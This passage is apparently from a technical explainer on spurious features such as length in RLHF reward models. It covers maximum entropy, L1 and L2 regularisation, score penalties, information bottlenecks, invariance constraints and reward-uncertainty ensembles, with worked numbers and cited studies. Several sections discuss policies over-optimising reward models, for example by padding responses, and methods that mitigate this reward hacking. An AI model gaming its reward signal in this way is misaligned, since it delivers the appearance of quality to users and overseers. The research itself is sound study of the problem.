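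Puli and colleagues propose losses that push all the score differences towards the same value. In the 80–20 example, equal differences require zero weight on length, since length adds to the winner's lead in one group and subtracts from it in the other. But Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) show in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that controlling margins isn't always enough, because margin maximisation isn't the only cause of the problem. Linear networks that minimise squared error learn features faster when large groups of examples share them, and these features keep more influence after training if the examples within each group vary.

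### Minimax entropy and learned features

A neural reward model also learns its features. Since the smallest log loss equals the greatest entropy, learning them by reducing the loss means solving

minimise over feature sets F: the maximum of H(p) over models p that match the data on F

Song-Chun Zhu, Ying Nian Wu and David Mumford called this principle minimax entropy in 1997 and used it to select features for modelling visual textures. In *Minimax entropy* (2025), Carcamo, Weaver and colleagues derive it from data compression. For given features, the MaxEnt model provides the shortest description of the data, and the best features make that description as short as possible. Farnia and Tse derive a version for classification, which selects the features that minimize the worst-case uncertainty about the label.

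Carcamo and colleagues also show that, if the feature averages are exact, the entropy of the MaxEnt model minus the entropy of the true distribution equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. In the original 100 comparisons, the length-only model's divergence from the true distribution is therefore 0.647 − 0.562 = 0.085. Choosing the features that minimise the model's entropy brings it as close as possible to how people choose, including any annotator biases.

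To avoid testing every combination of features, Carcamo and colleagues suggest adding one feature at a time, always the one that lowers the entropy most. If exact quality is available, this procedure selects it, and adding length would not lower the entropy further. With the measure of quality that is right only 80% of the time, that measure and length lower the entropy equally at first, and the procedure ends up using both.

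If the features are unrestricted, minimax entropy favours ones that make the data separable. A feature equal to 1 for every chosen response and 0 for every rejected one would leave no entropy, and a large enough network can approximate it by memorising the training set. *Minimum Description Length Principle for Maximum Entropy Model Selection* (2012) describes minimax entropy as a special case of a broader rule that also penalises a set of features for how well it could fit arbitrary data. Minimax entropy omits this penalty because it treats all feature sets as equally complex. The penalty would discourage memorisation, but not necessarily a preference for length, which is much simpler to compute than correctness.

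### Training for a single epoch

One objection is that large reward models don't reach a perfect fit, because developers often train them for only one epoch, a single pass through the data. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which a reward model's loss on test data rose after the first epoch. The AI company Cohere reports in *Command A* (2025) that its reward models memorised so much that performance collapsed on a second pass. It therefore trained them in two stages on different data, and the first stage was a single epoch on roughly 4 million examples.

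The reply refutes the strict version of the argument. In a single pass over distinct comparisons, the model predicts each one before training on it, so it can't have memorised the answer. Human choices are also noisy, so no reward model could predict all of them on new data, and the weights that minimise the expected loss are usually finite. The finished model's predictions therefore don't have zero entropy, the model isn't the largest-margin separator, and one odd comparison wouldn't drive a score to infinity.

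But much of the concern about spurious features doesn't depend on a perfect fit. Moya and colleagues identify two sources of spurious weight, a feature's own association with winning and its correlation with core features, and both are properties of the whole population of comparisons. Minimax entropy also applies from the start of training, because each update to the earlier layers follows the slope of the same loss.

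Stopping early can even increase the reliance on length, as in the 100 comparisons. A network can also learn the two features at different speeds. In a simplified neural-network model, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) finds that the spurious feature initially grows faster exactly when

spurious strength × (2α − 1) > core strength

where α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature matches the label and strength is the size of a feature's signal in the input. At α = 0.8, the spurious signal has to be at least 1.67 times as strong. Length could plausibly meet this condition, since it is much easier to detect than a subtle factual error.

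*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a stronger result for training that never reuses an example. A two-layer network is trained with logistic loss on labels that depend on whether two inputs differ, which is the core pattern. A third, spurious input matches the label in nearly all examples. The network learns the spurious input first, so its predictions become confident on most examples, and this shrinks the gradient it needs to learn the core pattern. After roughly the number of examples it would need to learn that pattern if the spurious input were absent, its accuracy approaches 100% where the spurious input matches the label and zero where it doesn't. In simulations with more examples where the two conflict, the network eventually learned the core pattern but also kept the spurious feature. The labels in this model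 contain no noise. With human choices, continuing errors keep the gradients larger, so the spurious input may suppress the core pattern less.

The most direct evidence on large reward models is more encouraging. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters for a single epoch on 15 million comparisons derived from votes on the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Very early in training, accuracy was 82% when the chosen response was longer and only 57% when it was shorter. As training continued, accuracy stayed roughly stable when the chosen response was longer and rose steadily when it was shorter. Predictions also became less correlated with length as the data and the models grew.

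Wang and colleagues conclude that the models at first relied too heavily on style, partly because their predictions correlated with length more strongly than people's choices did. That comparison is weak evidence, because a model that doesn't use length can show the same pattern. In the original 100 comparisons, a quality-only model always picks the better response, which is longer 80 times, while people pick the longer response only 65 times. The model agrees with people in 60 of the 65 cases where they chose the longer response (92%) and in 15 of the 35 where they chose the shorter one (43%). The change during training is more informative, and suggests that the models gradually learned other features that predicted people's choices and that a single pass over a very large dataset can reduce an early reliance on length.

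Few developers have 15 million comparisons, and some train for more than one epoch. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on smaller preference datasets, one with only about 7,000 comparisons, they trained for at least two epochs and kept the version with the lowest loss on held-out data from the same source. This guards against memorisation, but not against learning a preference for length that holds throughout the source, because that preference would also lower the held-out loss.

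## What regularisation removes and what it leaves

Regularisation adds a penalty on large weights to the log loss. In MaxEnt terms, it lets the model's feature averages differ slightly from those in the data. The penalty removes most of the weight on features that correlate with choices by chance. It does little to reduce the weight on length if longer responses really win more often, and one common penalty puts weight on length that the model would not otherwise give it.

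### Why exact matching overfits

Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, point out that a sample average almost never equals the true expected value, so the true distribution violates constraints that require the two to match. They used MaxEnt to map where bird species live from records of sightings. Some of their features recorded whether a variable such as annual rainfall exceeded a threshold, with up to 58,064 thresholds per variable. A model that matched all those averages exactly would confine a species to the rainfall values at which people had already seen it.

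Comparisons have the same problem. Suppose labellers choose at random in 10,000 comparisons, and a reward model has 1,000 irrelevant features, each present in exactly one of the two responses. A typical fitted weight is about 0.02 from zero, but a thousand such weights add up to a typical score difference of about 0.63. The model then gives one response a 65% chance of being chosen when the true chance is 50%. Compared with always predicting 50%, its log loss is about 0.05 lower on the training data and about 0.05 higher on new comparisons.

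### Two ways to relax the constraints

The simplest repair is a tolerance band. Instead of Mₖ = Dₖ, require only that the model's average for each feature be within ε of the average in the data:

Dₖ − ε ≤ Mₖ ≤ Dₖ + ε

Each feature now has two constraints, so it needs two multipliers, aₖ for the lower limit and bₖ for the upper. Neither can be negative. Leaving out the terms that make the probabilities add up to 1, the Lagrangian is

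H + Σₖ aₖ(Mₖ − Dₖ + ε) + Σₖ bₖ(Dₖ − Mₖ + ε)

Write wₖ = aₖ − bₖ and collect terms:

H + Σₖ wₖ(Mₖ − Dₖ) + ε Σₖ (aₖ + bₖ)

The first two terms are the Lagrangian of the exact problem, which led to the log loss. An average can't be at both ends of the band at once, so one of aₖ and bₖ is zero and their sum is |wₖ|. The dual problem is therefore to minimise

log loss + ε Σₖ |wₖ|

This is the L1 penalty, and its strength is the width of the tolerance on either side. A feature gets a positive weight only if the model's average for it would otherwise fall below the tolerance band, and a negative weight only if that average would otherwise rise above it. If the other features already bring the average inside the band, the weight is exactly zero. A feature therefore needs to be only approximately redundant to get zero weight, which often happens in real samples, while exact redundancy almost never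 does.

The other repair has no hard limits and charges for the mismatch instead. Maximise

H − (1/2α) Σₖ (Mₖ − Dₖ)²

Call the mismatch uₖ and give the equation uₖ = Mₖ − Dₖ the multiplier wₖ. The terms that contain uₖ are −wₖuₖ − uₖ²/2α, which are greatest at uₖ = −αwₖ, where they equal αwₖ²/2. The dual problem is to minimise

log loss + (α/2) Σₖ wₖ²

With the squared L2 penalty, also known as ridge, the solution satisfies Mₖ = Dₖ − αwₖ. For every feature with a non-zero weight, the model's average Mₖ therefore differs from the data average Dₖ by an amount proportional to that weight.

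| Treatment of the averages | Penalty on the weights | Equivalent prior on each weight |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | None | Flat |
| Each within ε | ε Σ\|wₖ\| | Laplace, with a sharp peak at zero |
| Squared cost on the mismatch | (α/2) Σwₖ² | Gaussian |

Mohri states the L1 duality for conditional models, which include reward models, and gives the priors that correspond to L1 and L2 regularisation. Uffink objects to treating sample averages as exact expected values. Both forms of regularisation avoid this by letting the model's expected values differ from the sample averages.

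The L1 tolerance and the squared penalty also both keep the weights finite when the data are separable, but they affect the weight on length differently. In the 100 comparisons where the better response always wins and is longer in 80, gradient descent without a penalty left a weight of up to 0.69 on length. An L1 tolerance of 0.023 gave quality a weight of 3.75 and length a weight of zero. A squared penalty with α = 0.01 gave quality a weight of 3.19 and still left 0.54 on length.

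### How wide the band should be

The band should be wide enough to contain the true averages and no wider. Suppose there are K features with values between 0 and 1, and N independent choices. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given sample average misses its true value by more than ε is at most 2 exp(−2Nε²). Allowing for all K features and setting the total chance of a miss to δ gives

ε = √(ln(2K/δ) / 2N)

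With this tolerance, Dudík and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted weights ŵ satisfy

true loss of ŵ ≤ true loss of w + 2ε Σₖ |wₖ|

for every other set of weights w. Their theorem concerns a single distribution rather than choices, but the proof, which Mohri sets out in three lines, also works for new choices between the same pairs of responses. For any weights, the true loss and the training loss differ only by Σₖ wₖ(Dₖ − mₖ), where mₖ is the true average. If every average is within ε, that difference is at most ε Σ|wₖ|. So the true loss of ŵ is at most its penalised training loss. This is at most the penalised training loss of w, because ŵ minimises that quantity, and moving from the training loss of w back to its true loss costs another ε Σ|wₖ|.

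For 1,000 features, 10,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the tolerance is 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points of a feature's win rate. If the best model has a weight of 1.10 on quality and zero on everything else, the bound on the extra loss is 0.051. When only quality enters the model, the actual extra loss is about 0.001, because the tolerance lowers the weight on quality only from 1.10 to 0.98. A million features would widen the tolerance to only 3.0 percentage points.

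Squared (L2) penalties have weaker guarantees than L1 penalties when most features are irrelevant. If a few features matter and the number of irrelevant ones grows, Dudík and colleagues' bound for L2 grows with the square root of the number of features, while their bound for L1 grows only with the square root of the logarithm of that number. They add that L2 may do better in practice than its bound suggests.

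In their bird data, the best tolerance for threshold features was about one standard error, much narrower than the theory recommends. For the win rates here, that would be half a percentage point. About a third of irrelevant features would fall outside such a band by chance, though they would get very small weights.

Mohri bounds how often logistic regression picks the wrong option, for new prompts as well as new choices. The bound is the training loss plus terms that shrink as the sample grows and increase with the total size of the weights. Like the other bound, it assumes that the new data come from the same source as the training data.

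### Chance and stable correlation, in numbers

Suppose each feature's difference between the chosen and rejected responses is either 1 or −1 in every comparison. For an irrelevant feature, the average difference has a standard error of 0.01 after 10,000 comparisons. Among 1,000 such features, the largest average is typically about 0.03, or a win rate of 51.7%. Length has a 65% win rate, so its average is 0.3, about 30 standard errors from zero. The tolerance of 2.3 points in win rate is 0.046 on this scale, so it excludes these irrelevant features but not length.

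The next table shows how this changes with the number of comparisons. Each weight comes from a model with a single feature, fitted with the theoretical tolerance for 1,000 features. The better response wins 75% of comparisons, and the longer one wins 65%.

| Comparisons | Tolerance, in points of win rate | Largest chance deviation, in points | Weight on length | Weight on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
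| 100 | 23 | 17 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 7.3 | 5.4 | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | 2.3 | 1.7 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.61 | 1.09 |

More data raises the weight on length. At 100 comparisons the band excludes length only because the sample is too small to distinguish a 65% win rate from the highest rate that chance would produce among a thousand irrelevant features. By a million comparisons the weight has returned to almost its full value of 0.62. A fixed tolerance of 15 percentage points could keep length out of the single-feature model, but it would also cut the weight on quality from 1.10 to 0.41.

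The bird records also contain a spurious feature, comparable to length in reward models. People report more sightings near towns and roads, so a model could learn that birds prefer roads. Dudík and colleagues assume in these experiments that this bias is not significant, and deal with it in separate work. A tolerance derived from sampling error would not correct the bias.

When the model includes both quality and length, the redundancy argument still holds under an L1 penalty. In the 100 comparisons with noisy choices, a tolerance of ε lowers the predicted win rate of the better response by ε and that of the longer response by only 0.6ε, so length stays within its tolerance band and gets no weight. But quality must be measured exactly. In the example where measured quality and length each pick out the better response 80% of the time, the two features have identical statistics, so a penalty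 of any strength that treats features alike must give them equal weights.

### How a squared penalty creates spurious weight

A squared penalty can put weight on length even when people respond only to quality and the model measures it exactly. The straight-line approximation from Moya and colleagues' theorem shows this with little algebra. Let the true weights be 1 on quality and 0 on length, and let the two features have a correlation of 0.6. Without a penalty, the equations for the fitted weights are

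w_quality + 0.6 w_length = 1

0.6 w_quality + w_length = 0.6

and their solution is (1, 0). A squared penalty of 0.5 adds 0.5 times each weight to its own equation:

1.5 w_quality + 0.6 w_length = 1

0.6 w_quality + 1.5 w_length = 0.6

The solution is now w_quality = 1.14/1.89 = 0.60 and w_length = 0.30/1.89 = 0.16. (These equations come from multiplying the log loss by four, so a penalty of 0.5 here means α = 0.125.)

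The penalty makes the weight on quality too small, which leaves part of people's choices unexplained. Length correlates with that part. Raising the weight on length from zero barely increases the penalty at first, because the square of a small number is tiny.

An L1 penalty of 0.5 instead subtracts 0.5 from the right-hand side of the first equation, which gives quality a weight of 0.5. The remaining mismatch for length is 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which is below the penalty, so the weight on length stays at zero.

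| Penalty | L2: quality | L2: length | L2: length ÷ quality | L1: quality | L1: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

As the squared penalty increases, the weight on length rises until the penalty reaches 0.8 and then falls, but its ratio to the weight on quality keeps growing. The ratio matters more than the size of the weights, because a developer can make up for small scores by optimising the policy harder.

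L1 can also give weight to a spurious feature. Suppose there are two uncorrelated core features, correctness and completeness, each with a true weight of 1, and length has a correlation of 0.6 with both. An L1 penalty of 0.5 gives length a weight of 0.36 and each core feature only 0.29. Because length is correlated with both core features, a weight on length can replace part of both their weights while adding less to the penalty.

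*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) proves a general version of the ridge result for linear regression with squared error. The labels depend only on the core features, plus noise. The paper measures spurious reliance by replacing an input's core part with an unrelated one, such as putting a truck in front of a boat's blue background, and calculating the covariance between the model's prediction and the original label. Without a penalty, this covariance is zero in expectation.

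As a ridge penalty increases, test loss on data from the same source first falls and then rises. Bombari and Mondelli prove that the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in the range where reliance on spurious features is positive and increases with the penalty. The proof assumes enough examples per feature, and core features that have equal variance and are uncorrelated with one another. So a developer who tunes a ridge penalty on held-out comparisons will tend to choose one that adds some spurious weight. This weight may be small, because the best penalty shrinks towards zero as the number of examples per feature grows.

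The effect also occurs in large models trained without an explicit penalty. Bombari and Mondelli also study a network with a very wide, fixed random first layer and a trained output layer. They show that its predictions approach those of ridge regression on the original inputs, with a positive penalty even when the developer sets none. This hidden penalty depends on the activation function, the non-linear step between the layers. With 2,000 examples and a standard activation (tanh), the penalty was about 0.05 and the network clearly relied on the spurious features. With a nearly linear activation, the penalty was about 0.005 and the reliance almost vanished. A fully trained two-layer network with almost no explicit penalty also relied substantially on spurious features, both on images of coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks.

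### Penalties on reward-model scores

Penalising only the output weights of a neural reward model restrains it little, because the earlier layers can compensate for weights ten times smaller by making the features ten times larger. *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports something close to this. During training, the overall size of the output weights stayed near its starting value of 1, while the distance between the hidden states of chosen and rejected responses kept growing.

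They therefore added a penalty of λ times the square of the average score in each training batch. They tested 8-billion-parameter reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of responses separately from their quality. In its hard pairs the worse response has the more elaborate style, and in its easy pairs the better one does.

| Penalty λ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
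|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.0001 | 47.9% | 74.3% | 87.4% | 69.9% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

Accuracy rises where style favours the worse response and falls where it favours the better one, as it would if the model gave style less weight. Another team published the unpenalised model, so its training may have differed in other ways. But the model with the smallest penalty scores nearly the same as the unpenalised one, which suggests that the penalty caused most of the change.

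Hong and colleagues then trained a small language model twice, once against the unpenalised reward model and once against the one with λ = 0.001. With the penalty, average response length was 1,337 instead of 2,180, and the win rate on a test that corrects for length was 9.02% instead of 8.41%. The abstract reports this gain in win rate as a "7% increase", which is a relative figure.

It is less clear why the penalty works. Hong and colleagues say it pushes each response's score towards zero in proportion to that score, which would limit extreme scores. But when the formula they print is differentiated, the push depends on the batch's average score and is the same for every response. A network could largely satisfy such a penalty by subtracting a constant from all its scores, which would not change how any two responses compare.

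Other trials found no benefit. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) applied Hong and colleagues' penalty to a 2-billion-parameter model, which averaged 72.23% accuracy on another benchmark, RewardBench, against 72.25% with the ordinary loss. This doesn't contradict the RM-Bench result, where the overall figure also hardly changed, because an average can hide opposite changes in the hard and easy pairs.

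Xie and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which treats each choice as slightly uncertain, but accuracy fell to 69.95%. In MaxEnt terms, label smoothing shrinks the average difference between chosen and rejected responses by the same proportion for every feature, so it makes the model less confident without favouring quality over length.

*BaseReward* (2025), which describes a reward model for images and text, reports worse results as the weight of a similar penalty, the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, rose from 0 to 0.1. Dividing scores by the logarithm of response length didn't help either, and the final model uses no regularisation. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the training library TRL nevertheless includes a penalty of this kind as a built-in option, to stabilise later policy optimisation.

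These penalties fix the overall level of the scores, which the Bradley–Terry loss leaves undetermined, but they contain no information about which differences between responses should affect the scores.

A penalty can target a spurious feature if somebody specifies which feature is spurious. In the ridge example, penalising only the weight on length gives a weight of 1 on quality and 0 on length at any penalty strength. When quality is measured with 80% accuracy, a strong penalty on length produces the model that uses measured quality alone. That model has a higher log loss on the original source than the unpenalised model, so a developer who tuned the penalty on held-out comparisons from that source would set it to about zero.

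Penalising length in the policy's training objective can also leave a preference for length in place. *Reward Bias Substitution* reports on twelve settings in which Park and colleagues added a length penalty to direct preference optimisation. Responses became shorter, yet in eleven of the twelve, length still explained 19 to 37% of the variance in the reward implied by the trained policy.

Regularisation doesn't always require naming the spurious feature. *reWordBench* (2025) trains reward models to give similar scores to paraphrases of the same response, which discourages weight on anything that rewording changes. On the difficult chat questions in RewardBench, this roughly halved the accuracy lost when inputs were altered, including in ways other than paraphrase. Responses chosen by the more robust reward models, or written by models trained with them, won up to 59% of the time against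 those obtained with a standard reward model. Moya and colleagues' training on ties similarly acts as a squared penalty on whatever differs between two equally good responses.

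## Entropy of the policy, of the representation and over reward functions

The MaxEnt classifier leaves people's choices as uncertain as the feature averages allow. Other methods in preference learning use entropy for largely unrelated purposes. Some keep a language model's responses varied, some limit how much a reward model's internal representation records about a response, and some track several reward functions when the comparisons don't determine which is right. Keeping responses varied doesn't address a spurious feature in the score. The other two approaches can help, but only under conditions that human comparisons often fail to meet.

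### A bonus for varied responses

Maximum entropy reinforcement learning trains the policy to maximise its expected score plus a bonus for entropy:

E[r(x, y)] + α H(π(· | x))

Here H is the entropy of the policy's distribution over responses to the prompt x, and α sets the size of the bonus. The Lagrangian argument used for the classifier gives the solution

π(y | x) = exp(r(x, y)/α) / Z(x)

This has the form of the multinomial logit, but the score r is fixed in advance, and the probabilities describe what the language model writes instead of what people choose. The KL penalty gives the same solution if the starting policy makes every response equally likely.

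Any error in the score therefore directly affects the policy. For example, if the reward model has a weight of 2 on correctness and 0.5 on lists, the policy favours a response with a list over an otherwise identical one with odds of exp(0.5/α), and a correct response over an otherwise identical incorrect one with odds of exp(2/α). The corresponding probabilities are 88% and 99.97% at α = 0.25, and 62% and 88% at α = 1. Raising α shrinks both log-odds by the same factor, so no value of α removes the preference for lists while keeping the preference for correct answers.

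Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, tested whether the entropy bonus could at least replace the KL penalty as a guard against over-optimisation, where the reward model's score rises while quality falls. They trained Pythia language models of three sizes to summarise posts from the TL;DR dataset, with six bonus sizes from 0.01 to 0.5. GPT-4o-mini judged the summaries against reference summaries. They divided the bonus by the length of the response because a policy could otherwise increase it by padding the text.

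| Parameters | Entropy bonus, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, lower learning rates | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Over-optimised | Stable, win rate above the starting model's | Stable |
| 2.8 billion | Over-optimised | Over-optimised, win rate no better than the starting model's | Stable |
| 6.9 billion | Over-optimised | Stable | Stable |

The smallest model did about as well with the entropy bonus set to zero, so the bonus didn't cause its gains. Entropy fell during stable runs and rose during over-optimised ones. When Çağatan and Akgün reversed the bonus's sign to reward low entropy, the smallest model trained stably even at the higher learning rate, but no setting worked for the 2.8-billion-parameter model.

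Their explanation is that the entropy bonus doesn't pull the policy back towards its starting point. If training raises a response's probability from 0.001 to 0.1, the KL penalty on that response is the penalty's coefficient times ln 100 (about 4.6). The entropy bonus depends only on the current probability of 0.1, so it would be the same if the response had started at 0.1.

They ran each configuration only once, on one task and one family of models, so the odd result that the middle-sized model did worst may be partly luck. The bonus failed at all six sizes tested, which is harder to attribute to chance. The experiment measures over-optimisation in general and doesn't isolate any spurious feature, but the formula alone is enough to show why the bonus shouldn't be relied on to deal with such features.

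Çağatan and Akgün also show that the same objective leads to SimPO, a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons without a reference model. Solving the formula above for the score gives r = α log π + α log Z(x), and Z(x) cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared:

P(A beats B) = σ(α log π(A | x) − α log π(B | x))

The derived loss is the Bradley–Terry model with log-probabilities as scores, so the policy learns from the same correlations as a reward model would. SimPO also divides each log-probability by the response's length and adds a margin, but neither change follows from the derivation.

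### Compressing the representation

An information bottleneck limits what a model's internal representation records about its input. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, apply one to reward models by maximising

I(S; Y) − λ I(X; S | Y)

where X is the pair of responses, S the representation and Y the choice. The mutual information I(S; Y) is the amount by which knowing S lowers the entropy of Y. In practice, the network turns each response into a mean and a variance for each of up to 128 numbers, draws the numbers at random from those distributions and computes the score from them. Training adds a penalty to the Bradley–Terry loss for moving the distributions away from a standard normal. Recording a detail accurately requires such a move, which pays off only if the detail helps to predict choices.

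This should help with features that correlate with choices by chance, because they usually improve predictions too little to outweigh the penalty. The paper's theoretical guarantee also concerns this kind of error. It bounds the gap between training loss and loss on new data from the same source, and the bound shrinks as the sample grows.

Length is different because it can also help predict choices on new data. The bottleneck can still discard length in the original 100 comparisons, because it is redundant once the model represents which response is better.

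When the model measures quality with only 80% accuracy, length adds information, and compression, like a penalty on the weights, does not favor measured quality over length. If developers lengthen winning answers after the vote, length alone lowers the entropy of the choice to 0.500, compared with 0.562 for perfectly measured quality, so a representation with room for only one of them would keep length.

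Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. They argue that general compression can't guarantee that a bias disappears, because nothing in the objective constrains the biased attribute. Miao and colleagues' claim that people care about detail and not about "mere length" is plausible, but a bottleneck can separate the two only if the network measures detail well and the comparisons include long answers with little detail.

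The reported results are nonetheless good. Miao and colleagues' model was about as accurate as a standard reward model on helpfulness comparisons like those in training (73.7% against 73.6%), but scored higher on the TruthfulQA benchmark (46.9% against 40.6%). Policies trained with it wrote shorter responses on all twelve datasets they plotted. GPT-4 preferred these policies' responses on 54.5% of helpfulness prompts and those of policies trained with the standard model on 12.0%. When training with the standard model included a tuned KL penalty, the figures were 49.0% and 19.5%.

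We would expect shorter responses from a smaller weight on length, but also from a policy that over-optimises less for any other reason, and these experiments don't vary length while holding quality fixed. A later extension, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), makes the overlap with the KL penalty clearer. It repeated the comparison on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. On harmlessness prompts with Qwen2.5-7B, the bottleneck model won only 29.7% of the time against a standard reward model with a KL penalty, and lost 37.8%.

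### Entropy constraints with several environments

Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021), in *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, work out when low entropy is enough to exclude a spurious feature. They assume the training data come from several environments, or sources, between which the strength of the spurious correlation may differ. In a dataset of comparisons, each environment could be a different group of writers.

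Low entropy is enough, under some further conditions, if the core features contain all the input's information about the label. Their simplest example matches the one from Nagarajan and colleagues, where the better response always wins and is longer in a share p of comparisons. Quality predicts every choice, with or without a small weight on length. But at p = 0.8, a representation that records both quality and length has an entropy of 1.193, while one that records only quality has 0.693, so minimising entropy excludes length.

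In practice Ahuja and colleagues penalise the variance of the model's output, which is easier to compute. The penalty also speeds up the correction that gradient descent makes very slowly on separable data. With p = 0.9 and a penalty of 0.58, the weight on length falls to a thousandth of the weight on quality. After the same amount of time, ordinary training still leaves it at 9% or more of the weight on quality.

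This gain is limited for a reward model. When human choices are noisy and the core features contain all the relevant information, the fully trained MaxEnt model already gives length zero weight. If the core features lack some of that information, penalising the variance of score differences won't remove the weight on length. Under the straight-line approximation used earlier, the penalty divides every weight by the same number, so length would keep the same weight relative to quality.

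Low entropy can even favour the spurious feature. In another of their examples, the label depends on two core features together, plus noise, while a single spurious feature matches the label with fewer errors. The spurious feature predicts better, and its representation has lower entropy. Excluding it requires an invariance constraint, under which the same output weights must be optimal in every environment. Suppose developers expand answers after the vote so that the winner is longer 80% of the time in one source and 60% in another. The best weight on length is then 1.39 in the first source and 0.41 in the second, so a representation that includes length violates the constraint.

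Ahuja and colleagues tested both constraints on images of coloured digits, where colour predicts the label in training but this correlation does not hold in the test data.

| What colour adds to the digit's shape | Ordinary training | Entropy penalty | Invariance penalty | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Extra information about the label | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |

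In the second row, the entropy penalty raises accuracy only to chance, since there are two classes. Combining the penalties can also increase errors. On a linear problem with six environments, the error rate was 2% with the entropy penalty alone and 43% with the penalties combined. So when length carries extra information about the choice, protection comes from having data sources in which the correlation between length and choice differs, and a developer with a single pool of comparisons doesn't have these.

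### Keeping several reward functions

The MaxEnt classifier keeps the probabilities of choices as even as the data allow, but it normally ends up with one set of weights. An alternative is to keep every reward function that fits the data, weighted by its probability, and to act cautiously where those functions differ. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) proposed this for rewards that a designer writes by hand, treating the designer's formula as evidence about the true reward rather than as the reward itself. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the central assumption that designers tend to choose formulas that lead to good behaviour in the training environment. The formula is therefore weak evidence about the true reward in situations that never arose there.

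Comparisons can also fail to determine the reward function. If the better response had been longer in all 100 comparisons, the data would have determined only the sum of the two weights, 1.10. The table shows the scores that three equally well-fitting reward functions give new responses, relative to a short, mediocre baseline.

| New response | Only quality counts | Both count equally | Only length counts | Average | Cautious score | Worst case |
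|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better and one unit longer | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Better, same length | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 |
| No better, three units longer | 0 | 1.65 | 3.30 | 1.65 | 0.89 | 0 |

A policy that maximises the average reward across reward functions picks the padded response. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) notes that maximising expected reward is equivalent to planning with the mean reward function, so uncertainty about the reward does not change the policy's choice unless the policy is also averse to risk. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists ways to add that aversion, including maximising the worst case and measuring rewards against a baseline. Reward models need the baseline because two that differ only by a constant would otherwise appear to disagree.

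The cautious score comes from a formula in Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. An adversary may shift probability towards the reward functions that score a response lowest, but pays τ times the KL divergence from the original probabilities. The resulting score is

−τ log E[exp(−r/τ)]

with the expectation taken over reward functions. The table uses τ = 1. A very large τ gives the average and a very small one the worst case. If the uncertainty is Gaussian, the score is the mean minus the variance divided by 2τ, which is a common rule for ensembles, meaning several reward models trained separately.

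Caution favors the response that is both better and longer. This avoids the padding, but it does so by staying close to the training data, and it undervalues good short answers. To learn that quality matters rather than length, a developer would need comparisons on which the candidate reward functions disagree, such as one between a good short answer and a padded poor one.

The extension of InfoRM achieves similar caution without an ensemble. It penalises responses whose representations are far from those of the starting policy's responses, which Miao and colleagues prove is equivalent to a form of pessimistic reinforcement learning. Extreme padding should trigger the penalty, but making responses modestly longer within the usual range may not.

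*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward where ensemble members disagree or where annotators' judgements vary. This could discount a bonus for lists, on which labellers split evenly, but not one for flattery, on which they largely agree. In *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, Hong, Tang and Wang (2026) train a model to output a distribution over the probability that one response beats another, with a penalty that pulls the distribution towards a uniform prior. At full strength, the penalty makes the ideal estimate after one observed win 2/3 instead of 1. This limits overconfidence, but it doesn't represent rival explanations of why the response won. Their model's accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 60.5% to 70.8% as they showed it more example comparisons at test time, which are new evidence about which qualities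 count.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) criticizes standard reward models for giving a single overconfident score and for exploiting spurious correlations. Fixing the overconfidence does not necessarily remove the spurious correlations. In the example where quality is measured with 80% accuracy, the best weight on length is 0.47. If a developer trains an ensemble on resampled versions of 10,000 comparisons, the members' weights on length typically differ from that value by about 0.02. Nearly all of them reward padding by the same amount, so their variance is tiny and the cautious score almost equals the average. More data from the same source brings their weights even closer together.

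Networks with different random starting points may vary more than this linear model does, but Hahami and colleagues cite Eisenstein and colleagues, who found that members of real ensembles can also share failure modes. The cited work also found that taking the worst case can do worse than averaging when the ensemble is small or its members are too alike.

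## What reward models trained on human comparisons rely on

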